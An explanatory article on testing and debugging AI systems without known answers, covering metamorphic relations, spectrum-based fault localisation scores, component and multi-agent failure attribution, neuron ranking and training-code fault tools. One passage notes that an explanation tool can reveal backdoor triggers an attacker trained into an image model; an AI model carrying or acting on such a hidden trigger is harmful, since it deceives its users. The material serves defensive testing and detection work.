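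The burst-pipe answers contradict Malek's assumption. Since s agrees with d, and a agrees with b, all four would have to be right, but s contradicts a, so some wrong answers must agree with each other. This is common in language models. In most of the groups where Cho and colleagues found a wrong source answer, the relation still held. It is probably less common in conventional programs that return numbers, because a number can be wrong in many ways and a yes-or-no answer in only one. Good results for FAILTIM on conventional software would therefore be weak evidence that it works on a language model.

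### Whether follow-up inputs fail more often

If follow-up inputs usually caused the violations, testers could attribute violations to them by default. Cho and colleagues had labels for their source inputs, which give some evidence on whether this is the case. The table shows violated groups as a percentage of all groups for each task, split by whether the source answer matched its label.

| Task | Violated, source right | Violated, source wrong |
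|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 13% | 6% |
| Question answering | 9% | 3% |
| Sentiment | 22% | 5% |
| Relationship extraction | 4% | 30% |

In the first three tasks, the source answer was right in two-thirds to four-fifths of the violated groups, which suggests that the follow-up answer was usually the wrong one. The relationship extraction results suggest the opposite, but that task's labels are unreliable for judging which answer was wrong, because the researchers picked each label at random from several correct relationships.

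One of the 36 relations is a control, in which the model receives the same input twice and should give the same answer. The model still violated it in about 10 percent of 11,206 groups, and the source answer was right in roughly 44 percent of those violations. A relation that inserts extra words was tested on almost as many groups. The model violated it in 17 percent of them, and the source answer was right in about 56 percent of those violations. Changing the input therefore seems to shift errors towards the follow-up, though only modestly in this comparison.

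Two things probably exaggerate the effect. Some transformations garble the question, so the follow-up answer looks wrong because the test is faulty. The source inputs also came from public datasets that the models had probably seen in training, which would make those inputs easier than the rewritten versions. An insurer's assistant would have no such advantage on its source inputs, because customers write new questions.

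Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found similar evidence in image recognition. In *Follow-up Test Cases are Better Than Source Test Cases in Metamorphic Testing*, they tested three neural networks using 70,000 images of handwritten digits and six sets of relations, and concluded that the follow-up images were better at detecting faults than the source images. Testers with no other evidence should therefore lean towards blaming the follow-up. They should be especially wary of a high score for a source input when one transformation produced all the follow-ups that disagree with it, because disagreements with a common cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

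### Breaking the tie

More paraphrases of the same type are unlikely to show which input the assistant got wrong in the burst-pipe case. If a, b and c all use the insurance term "escape of water", which the assistant confuses with flooding, any further paraphrase with that term will probably receive the same wrong answer and increase the majority against s. A different kind of relation is more likely to help. The tester could ask whether the policy *excludes* burst pipes, which should get the opposite answer, or require each reply to cite a clause and check that the clause mentions pipes. Like any assertion, the clause check tests each reply separately, so a failure identifies a single reply.

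*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) also tests one answer at a time. Its method generates several versions of the answer, some with the same meaning and some with the opposite, and classifies each as factual or not. If the answer is true, the versions with the same meaning should be classified as factual and the opposites should not. A tester could run this on both "yes" and "no" and see which passes more of these checks. But if the model being tested also does the classifying, a mistake it makes consistently will go undetected.

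A second model may not make the same mistake. *SAC3* (2023) describes a method that rewords the question and puts it to another model. In its example, "Is 3691 a prime number?", the second model correctly answers that it is, contradicting the tested model. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), notes that the method is meant for questions a model consistently gets wrong, where asking it again doesn't help. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that a second model improved the detection of false answers even when it was weaker than the tested model. To limit use of the second model, its method consults that model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. This would include a three-to-two split but exclude a question on which every answer was wrong in the same way.

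Different models also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. The paper concludes that better models or access to source documents will improve reliability, but consensus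 will not.

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always agree, so it matters whether they are wrong about the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some pairs of models are much more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers from two models in which at least one answer is wrong, and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent. An insurer could measure it on a small set of labelled questions before choosing a second model, and could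 give that model the policy document to read.

The most reliable way to find out which answer is wrong is to ask a person who knows the right one. Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to choose which inputs people should label, which takes far less work than labelling everything. In the burst-pipe case, labelling the top-ranked input shows which of the five answers are right, because the questions mean the same thing and only two answers are possible. If the policy covers burst pipes, s and d are right and the other three are wrong, despite the ranking. With free-text answers, one label may reveal less, because a, b and c are not necessarily right if s is wrong.

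## Ranking suspects by how often they appear in violations

Testers can look for the cause of violations even when they can't tell which input in a group the model got wrong. Ochiai, the formula that scored the five burst-pipe questions, is one of several used in a debugging technique called spectrum-based fault localisation. Engineers use these formulas to score the parts of a program, assuming that a part that runs mostly in failed tests is more likely to contain the fault than one that runs as often in passed tests as in failed ones. *Combining Dynamic Slicing and Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2025) cites a survey in which about 30 percent of publications on fault localisation dealt with this technique, more than with any other.

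### Four counts for each suspect

The same paper's example is a Java program that warns drivers who are too close to the car in front. It calculates the braking distance from the speed and the road's friction, and warns the driver if that distance exceeds 80 percent of the gap between the cars. In rain, it should multiply the friction by 0.8, but the faulty version multiplies it by 0.85 and so underestimates the braking distance.

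Four tests compare the program's distance and warning with the right answers. The gap is 10 metres in test 1 and 64 metres in the others. Both rainy tests fail because the program gets the distance wrong. The table, called a *spectrum*, records which statements ran in each test, and here it shows four of the program's statements.

| Statement | Test 1: dry, 15 m/s | Test 2: dry, 30 m/s | Test 3: rain, 30 m/s | Test 4: rain, 15 m/s |
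|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce friction for rain (faulty) | – | – | ran | ran |
| Calculate braking distance | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| Give a warning | ran | – | – | – |
| Give no warning | – | ran | ran | ran |
| **Result** | passed | passed | failed | failed |

(The paper's own table has "give no warning" running in test 1 instead of test 2. That must be a slip, because test 1 produced a warning, but it doesn't affect the counts.)

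The engineer then counts four kinds of test for each statement:

| | Failed tests | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the statement | e_f | e_p |
| Did not run it | n_f | n_p |

For "give no warning", e_f is 2, e_p is 1, n_f is 0 and n_p is 1.

A simpler method is to take the statements that ran in a failed test and cross out any that also ran in a passed one. *Software Fault Localization* (Wong, 2012) lists a method of this kind as "execution dice". It works here because removing test 2's statements from test 3's leaves only the rain adjustment.

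But if the tests checked only the warning, test 4 would pass, because the gap is so large that no warning is needed whichever distance the program uses. Test 3 would be the only failure, and it runs exactly the same statements as test 4, so crossing out the statements run by passing tests would leave no suspects. A score works better when a fault sometimes has no visible effect. Ochiai would still rank the rain adjustment first, at 0.71, ahead of "give no warning" at 0.58.

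### Tarantula, Jaccard and Ochiai

In the three formulas below, F is the number of failed tests (e_f + n_f) and P is the number of passed tests (e_p + n_p).

Tarantula = (e_f / F) / (e_f / F + e_p / P)

Tarantula scores a statement by comparing the share of failed tests that ran it with the share of passed tests that ran it. The score is 0.5 if the two shares are equal and 1 if only failed tests ran the statement. The formula is named after the tool in which Jones and Harrold introduced the technique. The tool's main idea was to visualise test results, according to the University of Washington lecture slides *Statistical fault localization* (2022).

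Jaccard = e_f / (F + e_p)

Jaccard measures the overlap between two sets, the tests that failed and the tests that ran the statement. It divides the number of tests in both sets by the number in at least one of them. A statement therefore scores lower when tests fail without running it or pass after running it, and scores 1 only if the two sets are identical.

Ochiai = e_f / √(F × (e_f + e_p))

Ochiai also measures overlap, but it multiplies the share of failed tests that ran the statement by the share of failures among all tests that ran it, then takes the square root. A statement therefore scores high only if both shares are high.

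| Statement | Tarantula | Jaccard | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce friction for rain (faulty) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Give no warning | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Calculate braking distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Give a warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas rank the faulty statement first. They would do much worse if the fault were in the calculation of the braking distance. That statement and six others in the full program run in every test. Statements that always run together have the same counts and therefore the same score, so a spectrum can't separate these seven.

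The paper also reports a small experiment with 18 deliberate faults in seven programs of 24 to 152 lines, each with five to eight tests. Ochiai ranked the faulty statement first for 15 of the faults and Tarantula for 13, and both always ranked it in the top five. However, these rankings give the faulty statement the best place in any tie. The paper also estimates that a programmer would inspect an average of 4.8 non-faulty statements before reaching the faulty one with Ochiai, and 5.9 with Tarantula. At most four statements can score strictly higher than one in the top five, so ties must account for some of those inspections.

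The formulas differ by only two faults out of 18. In a 2017 comparison of 156 techniques, cited by the University of Washington, Ochiai and Tarantula were indistinguishable.

### Replacing failed tests with violated groups

So far, someone has had to know which tests failed. Xie, Wong and colleagues (2010), in *Spectrum-based fault localization without test oracles*, removed that requirement with three substitutions:

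| With a full oracle | With metamorphic relations |
|---|---|
| A single test | A metamorphic group |
| Failed or passed | Violated or satisfied |
| Program slice: the statements that ran in the test | Metamorphic slice: the statements that ran in any test of the group |

The formulas stay the same, but e_f now counts the violated groups that ran a statement, and e_p counts the satisfied groups that did. Chen and colleagues explain that this is reasonable because, if a valid relation is violated, at least one run in the group went wrong. The faulty statement must be among that run's statements, so it is also in the metamorphic slice, which includes them all.

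A tester could apply this to the four runs of the braking program without knowing any of the right distances. (This illustration is not part of the original example.) Two relations follow from the program's specification. Rain cuts friction to 80 percent, so it should make the braking distance 25 percent longer at the same speed. Doubling the speed should make the distance four times as long. The gap to the next car doesn't affect the braking distance, so the tester can compare runs with different gaps.

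| Runs compared | Relation | Result | Reduce friction | Give a warning | Give no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 4 | rain adds 25% | violated | ran | ran | ran |
| Tests 2 and 3 | rain adds 25% | violated | ran | – | ran |
| Tests 1 and 2 | double speed, four times the distance | satisfied | – | ran | ran |
| Tests 4 and 3 | double speed, four times the distance | satisfied | ran | – | ran |

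The Ochiai scores change as follows:

| Statement | Known answers | Relations only |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce friction for rain (faulty) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Give no warning | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Calculate braking distance | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Give a warning | 0 | 0.50 |

The faulty statement still ranks first, but the ranking is less clear. When the correct answers were known, "give a warning" was not a suspect because it never ran in a failed test. Now it scores 0.50 because it ran in test 1, which gave a correct output but belongs to a violated group. A metamorphic slice covers at least two runs, so it is usually larger than the slice of the failed run alone, and it adds correct statements from the other runs to the suspects.

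The faulty statement's score fell for a different reason. Tests 3 and 4 return distances that are too short by the same proportion, so doubling the speed still quadruples the distance. The relation holds, so the group counts as satisfied and lowers the faulty statement's score, even though both outputs are wrong.

The choice of relations also affects how well the ranking can separate suspects. If the tester used only the rain relation, every group would contain a rainy run and be violated. The rain adjustment, "calculate braking distance" and "give no warning" would then all score 1. The speed relation can't detect this fault, but its satisfied group of dry runs separates the rain adjustment from the other two.

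### How much the larger slices cost

Xie and colleagues tested their method on grep, a Unix program that searches text for a pattern. They ranked suspects with the Tarantula, Jaccard and Ochiai formulas, once using metamorphic slices and violations and once using ordinary slices and known test results. They found no significant difference between the two for test suites of the same size. However, one program is weak evidence, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. *Metamorphic slice* (Xie, Wong and colleagues, 2013) repeated the comparison on nine programs with three formulas and again found performance comparable to methods with an oracle. The method also uncovered two real faults in the Siemens Suite, a set of small programs used to test debugging techniques.

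The loss of precision did little harm, probably because a ranking depends on many groups together. A correct statement that belongs to one violated group will usually belong to many satisfied groups too, which lower its score. The ranking works less well when violations are rare. *Impacts of test suite's class imbalance on spectrum-based fault localization techniques* found that metamorphic slices became less effective as the ratio of satisfied to violated groups rose.

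All of these programs are conventional software, so the results say nothing about whether suspects in a language model would separate as cleanly.

Testers can also try to make the slices smaller. Chen and colleagues point out that taking every statement from every run is only one of many ways to build a metamorphic slice. Another is to include only statements that affected the output being compared. Both relations for the braking program concern the distance, which neither warning statement affects, so this method would remove both statements from the table.

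Evidence that narrower slices help is mixed, even when the right answers are known. *Combining Dynamic Slicing and Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* reports that narrower slices reduced the number of non-faulty statements inspected by 5 to 15 percent on average across 22 example programs. But for the 18 small faults described earlier, Ochiai's average worsened from 4.8 to 6.5, mainly because the rankings became much worse for two of the programs.

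### Input attributes as suspects

Scoring program statements is of little use for a neural network, because the model runs much the same code for every question. Almost every statement would appear in every group and get the same score. The formulas also work for anything else that a tester can mark as present or absent in each group. Engineers with access to the system can score its components or neurons, and testers without that access can score attributes of the inputs.

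Suppose testers run 200 metamorphic groups on the insurer's assistant, and 20 of the groups violate their relation. A script marks whether each group contains a long text, a numeral or a negation such as "not". It counts an attribute as present if any input in the group has it, which matches the definition of a metamorphic slice.

| Attribute | Violated groups with it (of 20) | Satisfied groups with it (of 180) | Ochiai | Tarantula | Jaccard |
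|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 12 | 28 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Long text | 14 | 90 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Numeral | 3 | 27 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

For negation, the calculations are:

Ochiai = 12 / √(20 × 40) = 0.42

Tarantula = (12/20) / (12/20 + 28/180) = 0.79

Jaccard = 12 / (20 + 28) = 0.25

Long text appears in more violated groups than negation does, but all three formulas rank it lower because half of the satisfied groups also contain a long text. It would therefore appear in many violated groups even if length made no difference. Ten percent of all groups are violated. At that rate, about 10 of the 104 groups with a long text would be violated, but 14 are. Of the 40 groups with a negation, 4 would be violated, but 12 are. Of the 30 groups with a numeral, 3 would be violated, and 3 are, which is why the Tarantula score for numerals is exactly 0.5.

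The excess for long text could easily be due to chance. If violations were unrelated to length, 14 or more would still fall in groups with a long text about 7 percent of the time. For negation, the chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 30,000. A tester who scores a hundred attributes would therefore expect several to match long text by luck, but probably none to match negation.

The scores can also mislead, and this matters more for attributes than for statements. Suppose the testers add "written in English" to the list and it is true of every group. An attribute that every input shares can't explain why some groups failed, yet its Ochiai score is 20/√(20 × 200), or 0.32, slightly higher than the score for long text. The same score would be reasonable for a program statement that runs in every test, because that statement may well be faulty. The attribute's Tarantula score is 0.5, which correctly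 marks it as uninformative.

Tarantula has the opposite weakness. If the word "greenhouse" occurs in only one group and that group is violated, Tarantula gives it 1.00, the highest possible score. Ochiai gives it 0.22 and Jaccard 0.05. With thousands of words as suspects, such coincidences would fill most of the top of a Tarantula ranking. The easiest precaution is to print the counts beside the scores and leave out attributes that occur in nearly all groups or in only a handful.

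Another problem arises if the transformation itself adds the attribute. For example, one relation might insert "not" into a question and require the opposite answer. Every group from that relation contains a negation, so if the relation is unusually strict, negation will score highly even if the assistant handles customers' own negated questions well. Violation rates differed greatly between relations in the tests by Cho and colleagues, so this effect could be large. Testers can avoid it by recording only the attributes of source inputs, or by ranking attributes separately for each relation.

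### Why a high score does not identify a cause

A suspiciousness score measures how closely a suspect is associated with violations. In the braking program, "give no warning" scored 0.82 with known answers, although nothing is wrong with it. Part of that score comes from the fault elsewhere in the program. In test 3, the correct program would have given a warning, but the faulty distance was short enough that the program ran "give no warning" instead.

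An attribute can also score highly because it tends to occur together with the real problem. Suppose the testers divide the same 200 groups by whether the question is about flooding:

| | Groups with a negation | Violated | Groups without a negation | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About flooding | 30 | 12 (40%) | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| About anything else | 10 | 0 (0%) | 145 | 2 (1%) |

The totals for negation are the same as before, 12 violations in 40 groups, so it still has an Ochiai score of 0.42. But negation doesn't raise the violation rate among questions about flooding or among the others. It scored well only because most of the negated questions were about flooding. "About flooding" would score 0.60 and rank first if the testers had listed it, but the formulas can't suggest a suspect that they left out.

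The association may also come from the test. A tool that paraphrases questions might sometimes drop the word "not", which reverses the meaning and produces a false alarm. If 8 of the 12 violated groups with a negation were such false alarms, discarding them would lower the Ochiai score for negation from 0.42 to 0.20. Reading the 12 groups takes a few minutes, and testers should do it before attempting a repair.

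For some conventional programs, engineers can analyse the causes of failure directly instead of relying on statistical probabilities. *Emerging aspects of software fault localization*, by Tse, Lo and colleagues, presents one such method, called semi-proving, which also needs no oracle. It treats inputs as symbols and works out mathematically when the program will break a relation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that violates its relation whenever its inputs satisfy a = 2b + 5. An engineer learns much more from this condition than from a single violation at a = 11 and b = 3. Engineers can restrict the method to selected paths when a program is too complex to analyse as a whole, but a language model with billions of parameters is a far harder case.

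Testers of the insurer's assistant can instead experiment by changing one attribute of a question and keeping the rest the same. To test negation, they could reword new questions such as "Is flooding not covered?" as "Is flooding excluded?", then run the same relations on both versions. If about 40 percent of the groups violate a relation either way, removing the negation made no difference. They could then keep the negation and replace flooding with theft. If the violations nearly disappear, the topic matters, although the testers still won't know whether the assistant misinterprets questions about flooding or retrieves the wrong policy document.

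## Locating the faulty part inside an AI system

If the insurer's assistant contradicts itself about flooding, the cause may be its search component, its language model or its filter. All three run for every question, so testers can't identify the faulty one by recording which components ran. Whether each component behaves consistently does vary, so testers need a check for every component as well as for the final answer.

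### Systems made of several components

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) builds a method on such checks. The tester first writes one or more metamorphic relations for each component. A component passes its *composite check* only if all its relations hold. SETA then runs the system on an input and on an altered version of it, such as a photograph with artificial fog added. It records a *trace* of each run, listing the components that ran and each one's inputs and outputs. Comparing the two traces shows which components failed their composite checks.

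SETA counts a pair of runs as failed if at least one component broke its check. Each component then gets a *failure contribution*:

FC = (failed pairs in which this component broke its check) / (all failed pairs)

Dividing a component's FC by the sum of all components' FCs gives its share of the blame, written α.

Suppose testers run the insurer's assistant on several hundred pairs of paraphrases, and 20 pairs fail. (This illustration is not from the paper.)

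| Component | Check | Pairs in which it broke | FC | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | fetches the same clause | 14 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Language model | gives the same answer | 16 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Filter | makes the same decision | 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The largest share of the contradictory pairs, 16, is attributed to the language model, but suppose that in 13 of them the search component had already fetched different clauses for the two phrasings. A language model will often, and rightly, give different answers when it is given different clauses, so those 13 pairs are little evidence against it. The testers can rerun them with the same clause for both phrasings. If the contradictions disappear, the search component is the part to repair.

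Chowdhury and D'Souza use a statistical score rather than blaming the first component that failed its check, because an earlier component may have made an error that its relations didn't cover and passed it downstream. The score doesn't distinguish a component that causes an error from one that receives it, and they describe the result as a correlation, not a proven cause.

Their main experiment used the vision system of an autonomous railway maintenance vehicle. An object detector finds signals, signs and other objects in camera images. It sends certain objects to five specialised classifiers, one of which reads the limit on a speed sign. The researchers took railway scenes from a public collection and added simulated fog, snow, blur and other disturbances. The detector passed its check if every object it reported in the altered image also appeared in its results for the original, with the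 same label and almost the same position. A classifier passed if its label stayed the same.

Only two of the five classifiers ever ran. The detector scored highest under all ten disturbances in the results, followed by the speed-sign classifier and then the classifier for main signals. In fog, for example, the scores were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The paper presents these scores as shares of the blame, but they may be plain failure rates, because their total ranges from 0.10 to 1.05 depending on the disturbance, whereas shares should always add up to 1.

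The ranking of the three components is consistent, but it doesn't show that the detector is the worst. The detector has to meet several conditions for every object in the picture, while a classifier has to meet one condition for one object. A stricter check produces more violations even if the components are equally good. The ranking also can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody planted a fault or otherwise established which component was faulty.

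The detector's check also passes a detector that finds nothing in fog, because it requires objects found in fog to have been found in clear weather, but not the reverse. On a railway, a missed obstacle is surely the worst mistake a detector can make. The published algorithm may also count the detector's mistakes against the classifiers, because in a failed pair it adds a point against any component that ran on only one of the two images. For example, if the detector misses a speed sign in fog, the sign reader doesn't run on the foggy image and may get the point.

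A second experiment, this time with known answers, used a system that combines the predictions of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a labelled set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers distorted the images and used the consistency of each classifier's answers to estimate its accuracy.

| Classifier | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
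| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

The paper names the custom network as the worst of the three, which follows from the estimates, but VGG16 had the lowest actual accuracy. The mistake would matter little because the difference is only 0.16 percentage points, and every estimate is within two points of the actual accuracy. The more serious limitation is that none of the three classifiers receives another's output. The experiment therefore shows that consistency can approximate accuracy, but it does not show that SETA can trace an error along a chain of components.

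### Teams of agents

Tracing a failure is harder when several agents share a task, because each may act many times and the order of their actions changes between runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a growing group of methods that try to identify both the responsible agent and the decisive step.

It isn't obvious which step caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure, and assigns responsibility to the agent that acted at that step. Suppose one agent fetches an outdated insurance policy at step 7, and a second agent has the last chance to compare the dates at step 20 but doesn't. By this definition the second agent is responsible, because the system could still have recovered until then. An engineer would probably want to repair the first agent as well. The definition is also hard to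 apply to language models, because they might correct an old mistake at almost any point. Rerunning the system many times from step 7 can show that failure was likely from there on, but not that it was inevitable.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) presents Famas, which applies spectrum analysis to agents. It repeats the failed task many times and ranks the agents' actions with a new formula that accounts for how often each agent and each action appears in the runs. Unlike a fixed chain of three components, agents do different things on different runs, so repeating the task produces differences the formula can compare. But the ranking needs some successful runs and a way to recognise them, so it would not help with a task that fails every time.

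Other methods ask a language model to read the log and identify the part that caused the failure. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this becomes expensive when logs are long. It also describes projects that deliberately inject faults into agent systems to produce logs in which the faulty part is known, for training and testing such methods. The injected faults may be easier to spot than those that occur naturally.

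### Scoring neurons

If the evidence points to the language model, an engineer might want to look inside it. A neural network consists of layers of *neurons*, small units that each combine numbers from the previous layer using adjustable weights and pass on the result. In their 2019 paper *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen proposed ranking neurons with the risk formulas that engineers use for program statements.

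Every neuron computes something for every input, so it makes no sense to ask whether it ran. DeepFault instead calls a neuron active when its output exceeds a fixed threshold. For each neuron between the input and output layers, it counts how often the neuron was active or inactive when the network was right and when it was wrong. It then applies Tarantula, Ochiai or a third formula, D*:

D* = e_f³ / (e_p + n_f)

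Here e_f and e_p are the numbers of wrong and right answers, respectively, for which the neuron was active, and n_f is the number of wrong answers for which it was inactive. Suppose a network gets 100 images wrong and 900 right, and one neuron is active for 60 of the wrong ones and 180 of the right ones. Its D* score is 60³/(180 + 40), or about 982. The score has no upper limit, so only the ranking matters. The same neuron's Tarantula score is 0.75.

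DeepFault then modifies images that the network classified correctly to make the most suspicious neurons more active. The network misclassifies many of the modified images, which Eniser and colleagues take as a sign that those neurons contribute to its errors. This is weak evidence by itself, because pushing neurons far beyond their usual activity might also disrupt a network that was working well.

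The counts require labels that show which answers were wrong. Testers without labels could use violated and satisfied groups instead, as Xie and colleagues did for program statements, and count a neuron as active in a group if any input in the group activated it. But this makes neurons harder to tell apart. Suppose each violated pair contains one wrong and one right answer, each satisfied pair contains two right ones, and a neuron's activity on one input is independent of its activity on the other. The neuron in the example is active for 60 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones, so it is active in 68 percent of violated pairs and 36 percent of satisfied pairs. Its Tarantula score falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

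Consistent mistakes, which were common in the tests by Cho and colleagues, cause a bigger problem. If a neuron makes a model give the same wrong answer to both phrasings, the group counts as satisfied and the neuron does not appear faulty.

### What happens when researchers change the suspicious neurons

A better test of a suspicious neuron is to change it and see whether the errors go away. Guo, Tao and colleagues did this with eight image classifiers in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (2025). Because some neurons normally produce much larger numbers than others, they refined the ranking method by giving each neuron its own threshold, based on its most common output values. They then used labelled training images to rank the neurons in one layer near the output, reversed the sign of the weights of the top 10 percent, and counted the errors on other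 images.

The error rate fell by an average of 2.90 percentage points, but nearly all of the improvement came from *adversarial* images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. The average improvement over the eight networks was 0.4 points when a fifth of the test images were adversarial, with two networks getting worse, and 6.2 points when all of them were. The networks had originally been wrong on at least 97 percent of the adversarial images, so any change that shuffled their answers would correct some and could spoil very few.

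Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in three sentiment classifiers built on the language model BERT. Reversing the top 4 percent of neurons lowered the error rate by 0.1 or 0.2 points on ordinary film reviews, and by about 4 or 5 points when 60 percent of the reviews were adversarial.

Reversing more neurons increased errors. When a fifth of the images were adversarial, reversing 30 percent of the layer's neurons raised one house-number classifier's error rate from 25 to 56 percent. The researchers explain that suspicious neurons also help to classify other images. Any repair that switches neurons off has this problem, because the same neuron may contribute to both a wrong answer about flooding and a right one about theft.

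The reversal experiment compared three ways of setting the threshold, but it had no control group of randomly chosen neurons. In a separate experiment that included this control, the researchers generated new images that made suspicious neurons more active, then retrained the networks on them. Accuracy rose by an average of 13.06 points, compared with 11.45 points when they used random neurons. Using suspicious neurons was significantly better in 37 of 40 comparisons, so the ranking contains some information. But the gain from using random neurons was 88 percent as large, which suggests that most of the improvement came from retraining on varied and difficult images.

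Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue against ranking single neurons, because an error passes through a sequence of them. Their method works backwards from the network's output, dividing each neuron's share of responsibility among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. It keeps the neurons with large shares, applies the risk formulas to them and connects the suspicious ones into a path.

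To test a path, the researchers synthesised images that activate its neurons one after another. The best version of the method had a fault detection rate of 96.75 percent, compared with 89.90 percent for DeepFault. Another version, which used a simpler procedure to synthesise the images, reached only 60.61 percent. The two versions also used different risk formulas, but a gap this large suggests that the rate depends heavily on how well the images are made, and not just on whether the path is right. The rate also measures errors that the researchers provoked. A path that can produce errors when its neurons are deliberately activated may have had no part in the errors that users reported.

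Time is another obstacle. Collecting the neuron counts took Guo and colleagues between half an hour and nearly three hours per image classifier, even though they examined only one layer of at most 512 neurons. They consider exhaustive analysis impractical for models with billions of neurons and suggest restricting it to selected layers. Testing such models from the outside may be more practical.

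### Which part of an input the answer depends on

The same formulas can rank parts of a single input, which requires no access to the model's internals. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) presents DeepCover, a tool that does this for images. It makes 2,000 copies of a picture, hides a random selection of pixels in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. A copy "passes" if it gets the same label as the complete picture and "fails" otherwise. The reference is the model's own label for the complete picture, so nobody has to know whether that label is correct.

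The formulas compare copies that pass with copies that fail, so the tool tries to produce enough of both by hiding fewer pixels after a copy fails and more after one passes. A pixel ranks high if the label tends to stay the same when the pixel is visible and change when it is hidden. The definitions printed in the paper reverse this and would rank the most important pixels last. The tool then starts from a blank image and reveals pixels in order of rank until the classifier returns its original label. The visible pixels are the explanation. They are sufficient for the label, but some may be unnecessary because a pixel revealed early can become redundant once others appear.

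DeepCover was right 76.7 percent of the time on a set of composite images where the researchers knew the relevant area, 6 percent better than the next best tool they compared.

Testers could treat the words of a question in the same way. Suppose a customer writes, "A pipe burst while my house was empty for two months. Am I covered?" The assistant says no, but says yes to most copies of the question that hide "empty for two months". Those words evidently decided the answer. Whether they should have depends on whether the policy excludes empty houses. The explanation would be the same whether the refusal was correct or mistaken, and Sun and colleagues state that their method does not consider whether the output is right.

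An explanation can still expose a failure when it points to something that obviously shouldn't matter. If adding the word "please" changed the assistant's answer, we would know something was wrong without reading the policy. Sun and colleagues used DeepCover in this way to find backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a model to respond to. If the explanation is a small patch in the corner of a photograph, it is suspicious whatever the photograph shows.

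### Faults in the training code

A network may also perform badly because its developers made a mistake in the program that trained it, such as choosing the wrong *loss function*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *DeepLocalize* (2021) distinguishes these mistakes from the badly trained neurons that DeepFault looks for in a finished network. It monitors the network during training to find mistakes in the network's structure.

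Such tools typically look for symptoms, such as most of the neurons no longer responding or the weights barely changing. But one cause can produce many symptoms. Hashemifar and colleagues compiled a table of eight symptoms, which lists a badly chosen learning rate (the setting that controls how much the weights change at each step) as a possible cause of seven and poor starting values for the weights as a possible cause of six.

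Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, compared four dedicated tools with GPT-4 on 22 faults. They planted 13 of the faults and took nine from questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site for programmers. Three of the tools monitor the training run, and the fourth, Neuralint, checks the program against 23 rules without running it. GPT-4 received the code, usually with a short description of the task and data, and listed possible faults. The researchers excluded DeepLocalize because they couldn't translate its output into a specific fault.

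The table shows *recall*, the share of the true faults that each tool reported, and *precision*, the share of its reports that were true.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Recall, real faults only | Recall, other fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
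| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 did far better than the dedicated tools, even though it had no information from running the program. It made six or seven suggestions on average, which helps recall, but its precision was also the highest. Some of its lead on the real faults may come from memorization, because its training data could have included the Stack Overflow posts. This concern doesn't apply in the same way to the planted faults, and GPT-4 found all 13 of them. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current ones would probably do better.

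The last column of the table comes from a further experiment. For each faulty program, the researchers knew one correct repair but suspected there were others. They changed settings one at a time, retrained the network ten times after each change, and kept the versions that did at least as well as the known repair. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. In one program that recognises handwritten digits, the planted fault was a poor choice of starting weights, and 291 other combinations of settings worked as well as the original.

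A tool that recommends one of those combinations has found a way to fix the program, so it seems unfair to mark its answer wrong. DeepFD benefited most when Kim and colleagues accepted the alternatives, and its recall nearly doubled. But if any of hundreds of changes would fix the program, it is less clear what it means to say the fault is in the starting weights.

The study covers only mistakes in the network's design and settings, not faults in the training data, which may well be the more common problem for a company like the insurer. A company that buys a ready-made model can't inspect the training data or the training code.

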